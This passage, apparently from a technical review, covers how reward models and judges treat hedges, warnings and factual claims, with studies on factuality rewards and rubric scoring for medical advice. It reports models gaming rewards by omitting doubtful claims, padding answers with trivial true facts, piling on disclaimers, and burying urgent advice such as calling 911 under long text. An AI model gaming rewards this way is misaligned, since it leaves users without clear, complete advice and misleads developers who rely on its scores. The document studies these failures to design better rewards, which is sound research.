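| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

The larger Llama model was far less affected than the smaller one, but GPT-4o's drop of 19 points shows that a strong model can still be affected. People were almost unaffected. In a small sample of 100 answers, they judged 87.3% of the plain versions correctly and 87.0% of the hedged ones.

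Hedging wrong answers had the opposite effect and raised accuracy. Llama-3-8B correctly rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 87.2% when they were hedged, because hedges made it more likely to call any answer wrong. A tester who used only wrong answers would conclude that hedges improved the judge.

The penalty for hedging also depends on the task. Llama-3-70B lost only three points when it had a reference answer. When it had to choose between answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, without being told that exactly one was right, it chose the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to the stronger model's answers cut that to 22.8%. Advice about medicines is closer to this second task because it seldom has a single reference answer. A judge that passes a factual test may therefore still penalise hedges in advice.

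Newer judges do much better on factual questions. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired a hedged correct answer with an assertive wrong one for 500 questions about common misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Warning the judges about the bias left Claude's score unchanged but raised Gemma's to 96.4% and gpt-oss's to 96.0%. The study does not report results for the unaltered answers, so it is unclear how many errors the hedges caused, but the improvement after the warning suggests that they caused some.

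Invented citations misled the same judges far more often. When the wrong answer cited made-up authorities, Claude chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 51.0%. So a judge that treats hedges fairly may still overrate a warning that cites a made-up study.

Some judges seem to favour hedges. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training an image-describing model on a language model's preferences made it use forms of "seem" about four times as often and forms of "appear" about twice as often. A plausible reason is that a judge checking for invented objects finds fewer definite errors in a hedged description. Tests should therefore check for bias in either direction. In a paired test on settled questions, a judge that favours hedges will score the hedged correct answer above the direct one.

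### Hedges in human preference data

Reward models probably learn part of their bias against hedges from people. Zhou and colleagues examined the preference datasets behind OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model and found hedges in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Annotators preferred hedged text 9% less often than plain text. The texts were different answers, not the same answer with and without hedges, so some hedged texts may have been rejected because they were worse in other ways.

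The reward model's own bias looked much stronger. Zhou and colleagues had it score openings with no answer attached, such as "I think it's", and plain openings averaged 4.03 while hedged ones averaged −1.86. Under the usual model of pairwise choice, a 5.89-point lead means winning 99.7% of comparisons. But when Fein and colleagues tested the same reward model on complete answers, it had the weakest bias of the five models tested, so testing fragments can greatly exaggerate the problem.

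In other preference data, the effect of hedging varies. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers and estimated how each one affected people's choices, holding length constant. In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. Reddit users favoured definitive, unqualified answers by 8 points. In the Community Alignment dataset, making the answer depend on the reader's circumstances changed the win rate by only 1 point. In PRISM, a set of conversations with people from many countries, asserting a definite opinion instead of staying neutral lowered the win rate by 8 points. A developer who mixes such datasets cannot predict from the mixture how the reward model will score a hedge.

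PRISM also offers rare evidence that people treat disclaimers and warnings differently. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of its ratings, which people gave in late 2023 on a scale from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and estimated how ratings changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation. Ratings were 2.14 points lower with more refusal or disclaimer wording, almost unchanged (0.05 points) with more caution wording, and 5.56 points higher with greater length.

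These results are associations, and a word list cannot distinguish a specific warning from stock advice. The average could also be near zero because a warning slightly bothers most readers but matters greatly to a few. Still, the result suggests that developers should test different kinds of caveats separately, because a scorer trained on such ratings may penalise "I am an AI, not a doctor" and ignore the ulcer warning.

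### A test for warnings in advice

The paired tests above mostly add a hedge to a short factual answer and score the answer as a whole. Passing them is weak evidence of how a scorer will treat a warning inside longer advice, especially if the scorer rates each sentence separately. A warning's value depends on the reader, so a developer can adapt the paired test by varying the reader as well as the added sentence.

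Start with the first three sentences of the ibuprofen answer, which cover the dose, food and back pain. After the dose, insert one of these:

| Added sentence | Text |
|---|---|
| Specific warning | If you take blood thinners or have ever had a stomach ulcer, ibuprofen is more likely to make your stomach bleed, which can be dangerous. |
| Generic warning | If you have any concerns or questions about your health, it is always a good idea to speak to a doctor, nurse or other professional. |
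| Irrelevant sentence | If you look along the shelves of a pharmacy or a large supermarket, ibuprofen is often sold in small cardboard boxes, which can be recycled. |

Each sentence has 25 words and two commas, so neither length nor a rule that splits sentences at commas favours one over another. The irrelevant sentence is true, so a check for false claims should not penalise it.

The next step is to score each version as a reply to two questions about the dose for back pain. One user adds, "I take blood thinners and have had a stomach ulcer." The other adds, "I don't take blood thinners and have never had a stomach ulcer." Only the first user needs the specific warning, but both mention the same risks, so a scorer can't pass by matching words in the warning to words in the question.

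A deletion test then gives each added sentence's effect on the total score. Subtracting the effect of the irrelevant sentence gives an estimate of what the warning earns beyond its length. Subtracting the specific warning's effect for the second user from its effect for the first shows whether the scorer responds to need. Different faults leave different patterns:

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
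| All three sentences lose about the same amount | The scorer penalises length, or anything beyond a direct answer |
| Both warnings gain about the same amount for both users | The scorer pays for safety wording |
| The specific warning gains equally for both users | The scorer recognises the hazard but not who needs the warning |
| The specific warning gains only for the user at risk, and the other two sentences gain nothing | None |

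With a sentence-level scorer, the tester should record both the added sentence's score and the change in the answer's overall score, because a sentence with a positive score can still lower the average. The tester should also record the scores of the other sentences, since a scorer that takes the warning into account might rate the dose as safer. Repeating the test with the warning before the dose and at the end of the answer would show whether position affects the warning's score.

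Raw score changes are hard to compare between reward models. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found that the average gap between a good answer and a rejected one was 10.7 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.8 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Losing one point for a warning is therefore a much heavier penalty in the second model. Dividing each score change by the model's average gap puts the changes on a common scale.

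If the scorer is a judge that compares two answers, each pair should appear in both orders. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

One example about ibuprofen proves little, so the test needs many questions on subjects such as medicines, cleaning chemicals and electrical repairs. People who know each subject should decide which users need which warning. About 50 independent questions give an 80% chance of detecting that a scorer rates one version higher 70% of the time instead of 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rate of 60% takes about 200 questions.

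Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) take two further precautions in JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark they present in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. The biases it covers include a preference for assertive answers over hedged ones. After inserting a feature such as assertive wording into one of two answers, they use a strong model to discard any pair in which the change reversed which answer was better. They then measure bias only on pairs the judge had ranked correctly before the change, so that they don't mistake a lack of knowledge for bias. Someone testing warnings can likewise check first that the scorer ranks a true statement of the hazard above a false one. If it rates "ibuprofen is safe with blood thinners" above the true statement, it lacks medical knowledge, and removing a bias against warnings will not correct that.

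The same set of questions can test hedges inside sentences. Because the evidence on back pain is weak, "may ease" should score higher than "eases". For the safety limit, "take no more than six tablets in 24 hours" should score higher than the same instruction beginning "it may be best to", because hedging a firm limit encourages people to exceed it. A scorer that penalises all hedges will fail the first comparison, and one that rewards all cautious wording will fail the second. Repeating both comparisons after a repair like Fein and colleagues' would show whether it has replaced one failure with the other.

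## Rewarding factual claims without teaching silence or constant hedging

Even a scorer with no bias against hedges can teach a model to leave out useful claims. A factuality reward checks each claim in an answer and gives credit for the true ones, but the model's output determines which claims get checked. The model can raise its score by getting more things right, leaving out anything doubtful, or adding easy facts. If the reward scores hedged claims more leniently, the model can also raise its score by hedging everything.

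### What a true-or-false score pays for

Suppose a scorer gives +1 for each true claim and −1 for each false one, then adds up the points. A claim with probability $p$ of being true earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average. The model therefore learns to make claims that are 60% likely to be true, which average +0.2, and to drop claims that are 40% likely, which average −0.2. If a false claim loses $k$ points instead, making a claim raises the expected score only when $p > k/(1+k)$, which is 75% for a penalty of 3.

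Readers may still want to hear about a claim that is 40% likely. A possible drug interaction can be worth mentioning at much lower odds, provided the answer makes the doubt clear. Whether the model learns to do that depends on how the scorer treats hedged claims:

| Rule for a hedged claim | Hedged, 40% likely | Hedged, 60% likely | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score it like a plain claim | −0.2 | +0.2 | Drop the 40% claim and state the 60% claim, hedged or not |
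| Ignore it | 0 | 0 | Hedge or drop the 40% claim and state the 60% claim plainly |
| +1 if true, no penalty if false | +0.4 | +0.6 | Hedge both |
| +0.4 if true, −0.2 if false | +0.04 | +0.16 | Hedge the 40% claim and state the 60% claim plainly |

Scoring hedged claims the same as plain ones gives the model no incentive to learn when to hedge. But if hedged claims earn full credit when right and no penalty when wrong, hedging raises the expected reward for every claim that is less than certain.

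If scoring ignores hedged claims but a separate reward for detail still counts them, a model can earn more reward by adding doubtful claims and hedging them, with no penalty if they are false. If the score is the share of claims that are true, ignoring a hedged claim also removes it from the count, so the model does best by stating its surest claim plainly and hedging all the others.

Under the last rule, hedged claims still gain or lose points, but fewer than plain ones. The model scores best by leaving out claims with less than a 33% chance of being true, hedging those between 33% and 57%, and stating the rest plainly. A developer can move these boundaries by changing the points.

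None of this works if the checker takes hedges literally. "Ibuprofen may cure back pain" is hard to refute because it claims only a possibility, so a literal checker would give it nearly a full point. This is another reason to store the hedge separately from the claim.

### Models that say less

*From Refuse to Richness* tested the strictest kind of factuality reward, which is 1 if every factual sentence in the answer has support and 0 otherwise. If claims are independent, adding one multiplies the chance of a reward by the probability that the new claim has support, so even a claim that is 95% likely to have support lowers the expected reward. Cutting an answer from 16 such claims to 12 raises its chance of a reward from 44% to 54%.

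The researchers trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 4,000 questions. For each question, two larger models listed the points that a good answer should cover, and a third merged the lists. An answer's coverage score is 0.8 times the share of required points it covers. Optional points can add at most 0.2, and only if the answer covers all the required ones.

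They compared the strict reward with a reward for coverage alone and with a mixture:

$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,W$$

Here $G$ is the strict reward, $C$ is coverage, and $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. In the table, "support" ("grounding" in the paper) is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence.

| Reward | Qwen support | Qwen coverage | Qwen claims | DeepSeek support | DeepSeek coverage | DeepSeek claims |
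|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Full support only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |
| Mixed | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 |

The strict reward nearly doubled Qwen's share of fully supported answers, but it cut Qwen's coverage by about a quarter and DeepSeek's by more than half. The mixed reward improved both measures on both models, although Qwen's gain in support was less than a third of its gain under the strict reward. The mixed reward also did better on creative writing, which was not part of the training. It raised Qwen's win rate from 20.8% to 29.2%, while the strict reward cut it to 10.8%.

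The mixture helps because leaving out a required point now lowers the reward. Suppose a question has ten required points and the rest of the answer has a 50% chance of being fully supported. Covering one more point adds $0.4 \times 0.8/10 = 0.032$ to the reward but brings an expected loss of $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the new claim is supported. Covering the point therefore raises the expected reward only if $p$ is above 87%. This threshold is lower than the certainty required under the strict reward, but it still discourages including important points that are doubtful.

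These results measure omission. The researchers did not count hedges, so the results don't show whether the models' hedging changed. Their judge also exempts sentences that need no factual support, probably including disclaimers such as "I am an AI, not a doctor". A model could drop facts and keep its disclaimers without lowering its support score.

A less strict reward can have a similar effect. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B on the average truthfulness of its claims, as estimated by a small reward model. On LongWiki, a test of long answers about Wikipedia topics, the share of claims that were true rose from 43.5% to 72.4%. But recall, which measures how many of the expected facts an answer contains, fell from 0.661 to 0.369. On another test, LongFact, recall rose slightly, from 0.614 to 0.633, but a judge preferred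 the trained model's answers to the original model's only 36.8% of the time.

Combining the truthfulness reward with a checklist of facts brought LongWiki recall back to 0.681, with 55.2% of claims true. Li and colleagues built each checklist by sampling eight answers from the original model and keeping the important claims that Wikipedia supported. The checklist encourages a model to state facts it can already produce, but it cannot include a warning that appears in none of the eight answers.

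### Padding answers with safe facts

A model can also raise the share of its claims that are true by adding easy ones. If one of an answer's five claims is false, adding five true but trivial claims cuts the error rate from 20% to 10% without correcting the false one. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes adding easy claims and writing less as two ways to game a factuality penalty in medical answers.

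*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2026) describes an early experiment in which a model combined padding with a disclaimer. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were "not readily available", and then recited many correct facts about immigration law. The disclaimer may have been honest, but it also let the model switch to a safer subject.

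Their reward has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

$T$ is the number of factual claims in the answer, and $F$ is the number of those with support. *VERISCORE* counts both, skipping advice and other statements it can't verify. $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model. $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the weights on detail and overall quality.

The first term works much like an average, so adding a claim raises it only if the claim's probability is higher than the term's current value. For an answer with nine supported claims out of ten, that value is 9/11, or 82%. Adding an irrelevant fact that is 99% likely therefore raises the score, even though adding a relevant claim that is 60% likely lowers it.

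The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. GPT-4o determined the win rate by comparing each model's answers with the original model's.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
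| Accuracy and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy and detail produced the model with the best accuracy and the worst win rate. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. A developer who tracked only the factual measures would have chosen this model. Adding the quality judge raised the win rate above 50% and slightly lowered accuracy, but too much weight on detail brought the padding back. Like a relevance scorer, the judge could also treat a warning as padding.

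Dou and colleagues make padding harder in a different way. They group claims that say much the same thing, so that paraphrases count once, and give more weight to claims that closely match a sentence in the answer. The factuality penalty $R_{\mathrm{fact}}$ is minus the weighted share of claims that their checker refutes or finds too little evidence for. They then phase the penalty in as the answer gets better by other standards:

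$$R = R_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda(R_{\mathrm{task}})\,R_{\mathrm{fact}}$$

$R_{\mathrm{task}}$ is a score from 0 to 1 based on a medical rubric. The multiplier $\lambda$ is close to 0 when this score is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95, so the model can learn to give a complete answer before it faces the full penalty for errors.

Factuality training cut the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and the share of uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. This is the best evidence here that a factuality reward doesn't have to make medical answers much less useful, though nobody reported the effect on hedges or warnings.

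This reward could still discourage warnings in two ways. It penalizes a claim with too little evidence as heavily as a refuted one, even if the claim is a well-founded suspicion about a rare side effect. Its phased penalty can also lower the total reward when an answer improves. Suppose a fifth of an answer's weighted claims are false or uncertain, and adding a required warning raises its task score from 0.80 to 0.90. The penalty multiplier rises from 0.08 to 0.92, so the total reward falls from 0.785 to 0.715. If only 5% of the weighted claims are false or uncertain, the total rises from 0.796 to 0.854, so the problem mainly affects answers with many such claims.

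### Penalising hedges by counting them

The hedge-counting penalty in *ClaimDiff-RL* discourages image captions that avoid errors by being vague. It allows a caption one hedging phrase without penalty for every full 90 words. With the paper's settings, one phrase above the allowance reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%.

The penalty cut hedging phrases from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words. On 160 images with human-written captions, invented details fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and missing facts rose slightly, from 0.76 to 0.80. On a larger validation set, however, the model's average error count relative to the reference captions rose from 0.52 to 0.68. Nobody checked whether the hedges that disappeared had been justified.

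The counter penalises honest doubt and evasion alike, so its list of phrases matters. The list includes "probably", "about", "hard to tell", and alternatives such as "A or B" when they concern objects, colours or numbers. The five-sentence ibuprofen answer has 72 words, so it would get no free hedges. The counter would probably catch "may" in the sentence about back pain and "one or two" in the dose, which would reduce the answer's reward by 18%, even though the "may" reflects real doubt and "one or two" is the correct dose. The paper acknowledges that a model can also avoid the penalty by using vague wording that is not on the list.

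The judge in the same system is instructed to penalise a hedge only when the image is clear, which should work better than counting phrases. A developer could drop the phrase counter and penalise only the hedges that the judge marks as unjustified. For medical answers, the judge would need evidence about each claim instead of an image.

### Paying for accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model state how likely each claim is and reward it for being right about that. Suppose it gives a claim a probability $q$, and let $a$ be 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it is false. The squared-error penalty is $(q-a)^2$. If the claim's real chance of being true is $p$, the expected penalty is

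$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The stated probability affects only the last term, which is zero when $q = p$. For a claim that is 60% likely, saying 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24. Saying 90% raises it to 0.33, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.40. Saying 30% also raises it to 0.33, so excessive doubt is penalized too.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting your true confidence gives the best expected score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) contrasts such rules with the usual reward for training reasoning models, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves that its squared-error loss has a version of this property for language models, which have to choose their confidence from a fixed set of tokens. The model does best by putting all its probability on the token closest to its real chance of being correct.

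Some penalties that look sensible lack this property. With the plain distance $|q-a|$, a claim with a 60% chance of being true has an expected penalty of 0.48 if the model's stated confidence is 60%, but only 0.40 if it is 100%. The model would learn to express certainty about any claim that is more likely true than false.

The squared-error penalty also discourages hedging everything to the same degree. Suppose half of a model's claims are 90% likely to be true and half are 50% likely. If it marks them all as 70% likely, its confidence is right on average, but the average penalty is 0.21. If it marks each claim with its actual likelihood, the average penalty falls to 0.17.

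This rule rewards only accurate confidence, so a false claim marked 0% gets a perfect score. The rule can also bring back omission or padding, depending on where the scale starts. If each claim can only lose points, the model scores highest by dropping every uncertain claim. If each claim earns 1 minus its penalty, a claim marked with honest confidence averages at least 0.75, so adding claims always raises the total.

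Giving one point for a true claim and then subtracting the penalty is a reasonable compromise. An honestly stated claim with probability $p$ of being true then has an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so a 60% claim earns 0.36 on average and a 40% claim earns 0.16. Likelier claims earn more, and stating a doubtful claim honestly never loses points on average. Subtracting another 0.1 per claim for the reader's time would remove claims below about 32%. That would include a warning about a 10% chance of a fatal drug interaction, so warnings still need a reward based on the harm they prevent.

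The same arithmetic can apply to words. If the scorer treats "may" as 60% and a plain statement as 100%, the squared-error penalty is lower on average for whichever is closer to the claim's probability of being true, so the model should switch from "may" to a plain statement when that probability passes 80%. This assumes that "may" always means 60%.

### Confidence scores inside long answers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, applied a scoring rule to long answers one sentence at a time. They trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. The confidence reward does not penalise a false sentence as such, but expects the model to give it a low score. For an answer with $n$ sentences, the reward is proportional to

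$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \frac{f_i \log c_i + (1-f_i)\log(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

where $c_i$ is the stated confidence and $f_i$ is a fact-checker's rating of the sentence, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $R_{\max}$ is a constant that sets the scale. This logarithmic rule is also proper, and it is much harsher on confident mistakes. Moving from 90% to 99% confidence in a false sentence raises the squared-error penalty from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles the logarithmic one from 2.3 to 4.6. Zhang and colleagues also tried linear and squared-error rewards and got the best calibration from the logarithmic one.

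They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions about people, places and other subjects that had come up in real chatbot conversations. The table shows results for new questions of the same kind, where each method rated the sentences of an existing answer. LUQ, the strongest earlier method, generates several answers and checks whether they agree. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Squared error | Calibration error | Rank correlation with accuracy |
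|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, asked for its confidence | 10.8 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| LUQ | 14.5 | 21.5 | 56.8 |
| Imitating correct scores | 9.1 | 15.2 | 51.1 |
| Logarithmic reward | 5.7 | 2.5 | 57.0 |

The starting model's calibration error looks good because its confidence was about right overall. But its scores hardly distinguished accurate sentences from inaccurate ones, and constant hedging is useless to a reader for the same reason. The trained model did well on both measures. On biographies, which it had not seen in training, its calibration error was 4.2%, compared with 24.1% for the starting model, and the correlation rose from 1.2% to 64.7%.

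When the trained models wrote their own answers, length and accuracy stayed about the same, so the models had not learned to say less. This can't be attributed to the confidence reward alone, because the training also rewarded informative answers.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to attach a meaningful level of doubt to each sentence, but Zhang and colleagues leave medical advice for future work. A high score on the ulcer warning would mean only that the warning is probably true, and the reader would still need to know whom it applies to.

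Doubt expressed as a number is easy to score, but most answers express it in words. Zhang and colleagues mention two earlier methods for expressing doubt in words in long answers. LoGU trains models to flag uncertain claims, and Linguistic Calibration has them write phrases such as "I believe". The researchers left both out of their comparison because such wording is hard to score automatically.

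### Whether hedging words track confidence

A reward can treat "probably" as a number only if the model uses the word consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models use hedges consistently across 11 sets of questions. They told each model to use a hedge when it was uncertain, with no more than one per sentence. To estimate the model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and measured how often the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They defined each hedge's meaning for a model as the model's average confidence across all sentences containing that hedge.

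This test is lenient, because a model can use "perhaps" to mean 90% as long as it does so consistently. On new questions from the same set, a hedge's meaning predicted the model's confidence with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, with GPT-5's going from 0.11 to 0.26. A developer who worked out what "probably" means on trivia questions could therefore misjudge the model's confidence on medical ones by about a quarter of the scale.

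Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order from one set to another, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B. The hedges' meanings also clustered in a narrow range, even though the models' estimated confidence usually ran from 0 to 1. Larger models still showed several distinct levels within that narrow range.

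The test measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time counts as confident. It also covers older models, and newer ones may use hedges more steadily. For the models tested, a reward that distinguishes plain statements from one or two grades of hedge is more realistic than one that gives every hedging word its own probability. Even those few grades need checking against the model's accuracy in each subject, because claims hedged with "may" could be right 60% of the time in one subject and 85% in another.

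## Rewarding safety warnings from a checklist without filling answers with boilerplate

Scores for truth and confidence give a model no reason to keep a warning about an unlikely but fatal danger. A rubric can reward that specific warning. A developer writes an item such as "tells people who take blood thinners to check with a pharmacist first", gives it a weight, and has a judge decide whether the answer meets it. But the same rubric may also give points for saying that the assistant is not a doctor, and a model will learn to include this disclaimer much sooner than the warning.

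### From a checklist to a reward

Each criterion $i$ in a rubric has a weight $w_i$. The judge returns a verdict $s_i$, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Most developers then use additive scoring, which sums the points and divides by the most that an answer could earn:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Criteria that describe bad behaviour have negative weights, and any result below 0 becomes 0.

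*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. A user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what could be causing it. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing concrete urgent warning signs earns 10 points, and avoiding a single certain diagnosis earns 9. Stating that the pain came on after a car accident, which the user has already said, earns 8.

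Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, and some are harder to meet than others. One gives credit if the answer "advises speaking to a healthcare professional for a proper evaluation", which would suit almost any medical question. Another gives credit for reasons to seek advice, such as the risk of ulcers from a vein condition, so the model has to know something about the illness.

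Thirty-four of HealthBench's criteria represent a consensus among physicians. Nine of them concern hedging, more than any other theme, and six concern emergency referrals. Two criteria apply to a user who writes only "My baby has a fever." The first requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency, without being "overly alarmist" or making the referral so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking help. The second deals with uncertainty about the baby, and requires the answer either to ask for the facts that decide whether this is an emergency or to say what to do in each likely case.

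A rubric can therefore penalise boilerplate and buried advice, but few criteria do. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require an answer to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. The corresponding shares in HealthBench are more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric writer can list the facts and disclaimers an answer should contain but not every way it could be bloated or misleading.

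### More disclaimers, no more safety

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical questions with RubricHub's rubrics. Three stronger models then checked its answers against the rubrics and separately rated them from 1 to 7 without any rubric.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer criteria met | 25.6% | 60.4% |
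| Specific factual criteria met | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions respected | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Rating for safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Rating for completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Rating for factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Rating for conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall rating | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Scores on disclaimer criteria improved more than scores on any other kind, but the safety rating slipped. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The stronger models preferred the trained model in 85.8% of cases when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original in 78.4% when they judged without it.

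This is the closest test so far of the prediction that rewarding safety phrases fills answers with boilerplate, but it does not confirm the prediction. The drop in the safety rating is small, and on HealthBench questions the rating barely moved, from 5.11 to 5.14, while the share of disclaimer criteria met rose from 45% to 56%. The category also includes advice to consult a healthcare provider, which is sometimes what the user needs. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the patterns as correlations, and they did not check whether the added caveats were similar across questions.

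### How the call to 911 got buried

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a more specific explanation, that the damage comes from adding up the points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on RubricHub's medical questions and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score under the criteria written for each conversation, the figure most studies report. Appropriateness is the score under the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training.

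With additive scoring, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same thing happened in all three training runs and with the larger Qwen3-8B. Answers became about four times as long. In one answer about an emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words. The reply about the baby's fever ran to 10,890 characters and failed both physicians' criteria.

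In a repeat of the experiment that saved the model every 50 steps, most of the damage came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9. A developer who tests only the finished model would not discover this until training ended.

The explanation is that some points are easier for the model to earn than others. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water can carry the same weight. Suppose each is worth 3% of the reward. With effort, training might raise the share of correct decisions from 50% to 60%, which adds 0.3 points out of 100. Raising the share of answers that mention water from 10% to 100% adds 2.7 points, and any model can do it. The reminder does harm even if the answer still includes the urgent advice, when it and thirty other reminders come first.

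Before any training, the researchers checked this incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed, in points out of 100. Besides additive scoring, they tried two rules that give credit only when every criterion in a group is met.

| Edit | Additive | Grouped | Grouped, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
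| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword the answer, keeping its meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under additive scoring, naming one item raised the score far more than deleting the key advice lowered it, so an answer that did both could still gain points. The loss from deleting the key advice was too small to distinguish from noise, since rewording alone moved the score by about a point. Even the strictest rule deducted only 2.2 points for the deletion. One likely reason is that many answers had already failed the group containing that advice, so they could lose no more credit there.

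Three remedies did not work. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. Tripling the weight of the criteria tagged as critical and removing the points for formatting and duplicates left it at 25.3. A strong drift penalty restored it to 49.3, but coverage rose by less than two points because the model had hardly changed.

### Making criteria stand or fall together

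Conjunctive scoring gives credit for a group of criteria only when the answer meets all of them. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, which for a penalty means avoiding the bad behaviour. The score for group $k$ and the total reward are

$$g_k = \prod_{i \text{ in group } k} q_i, \qquad R = \frac{W_1 g_1 + \dots + W_K g_K}{W_1 + \dots + W_K}$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $W_k$ is the sum of the weights in group $k$, ignoring signs. One failure makes the product zero, and no other criterion in the group can make up for it.

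*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls its version ProRubric. A language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical decision, such as ruling out an emergency, deciding on tests and saying where to go next. It rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, which names something that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. For the car accident, the emergency group is worth 59 points and fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. The training judge reads each description and gives each group one verdict.

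The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Additive, plus a criterion on staying in scope | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Original criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
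| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
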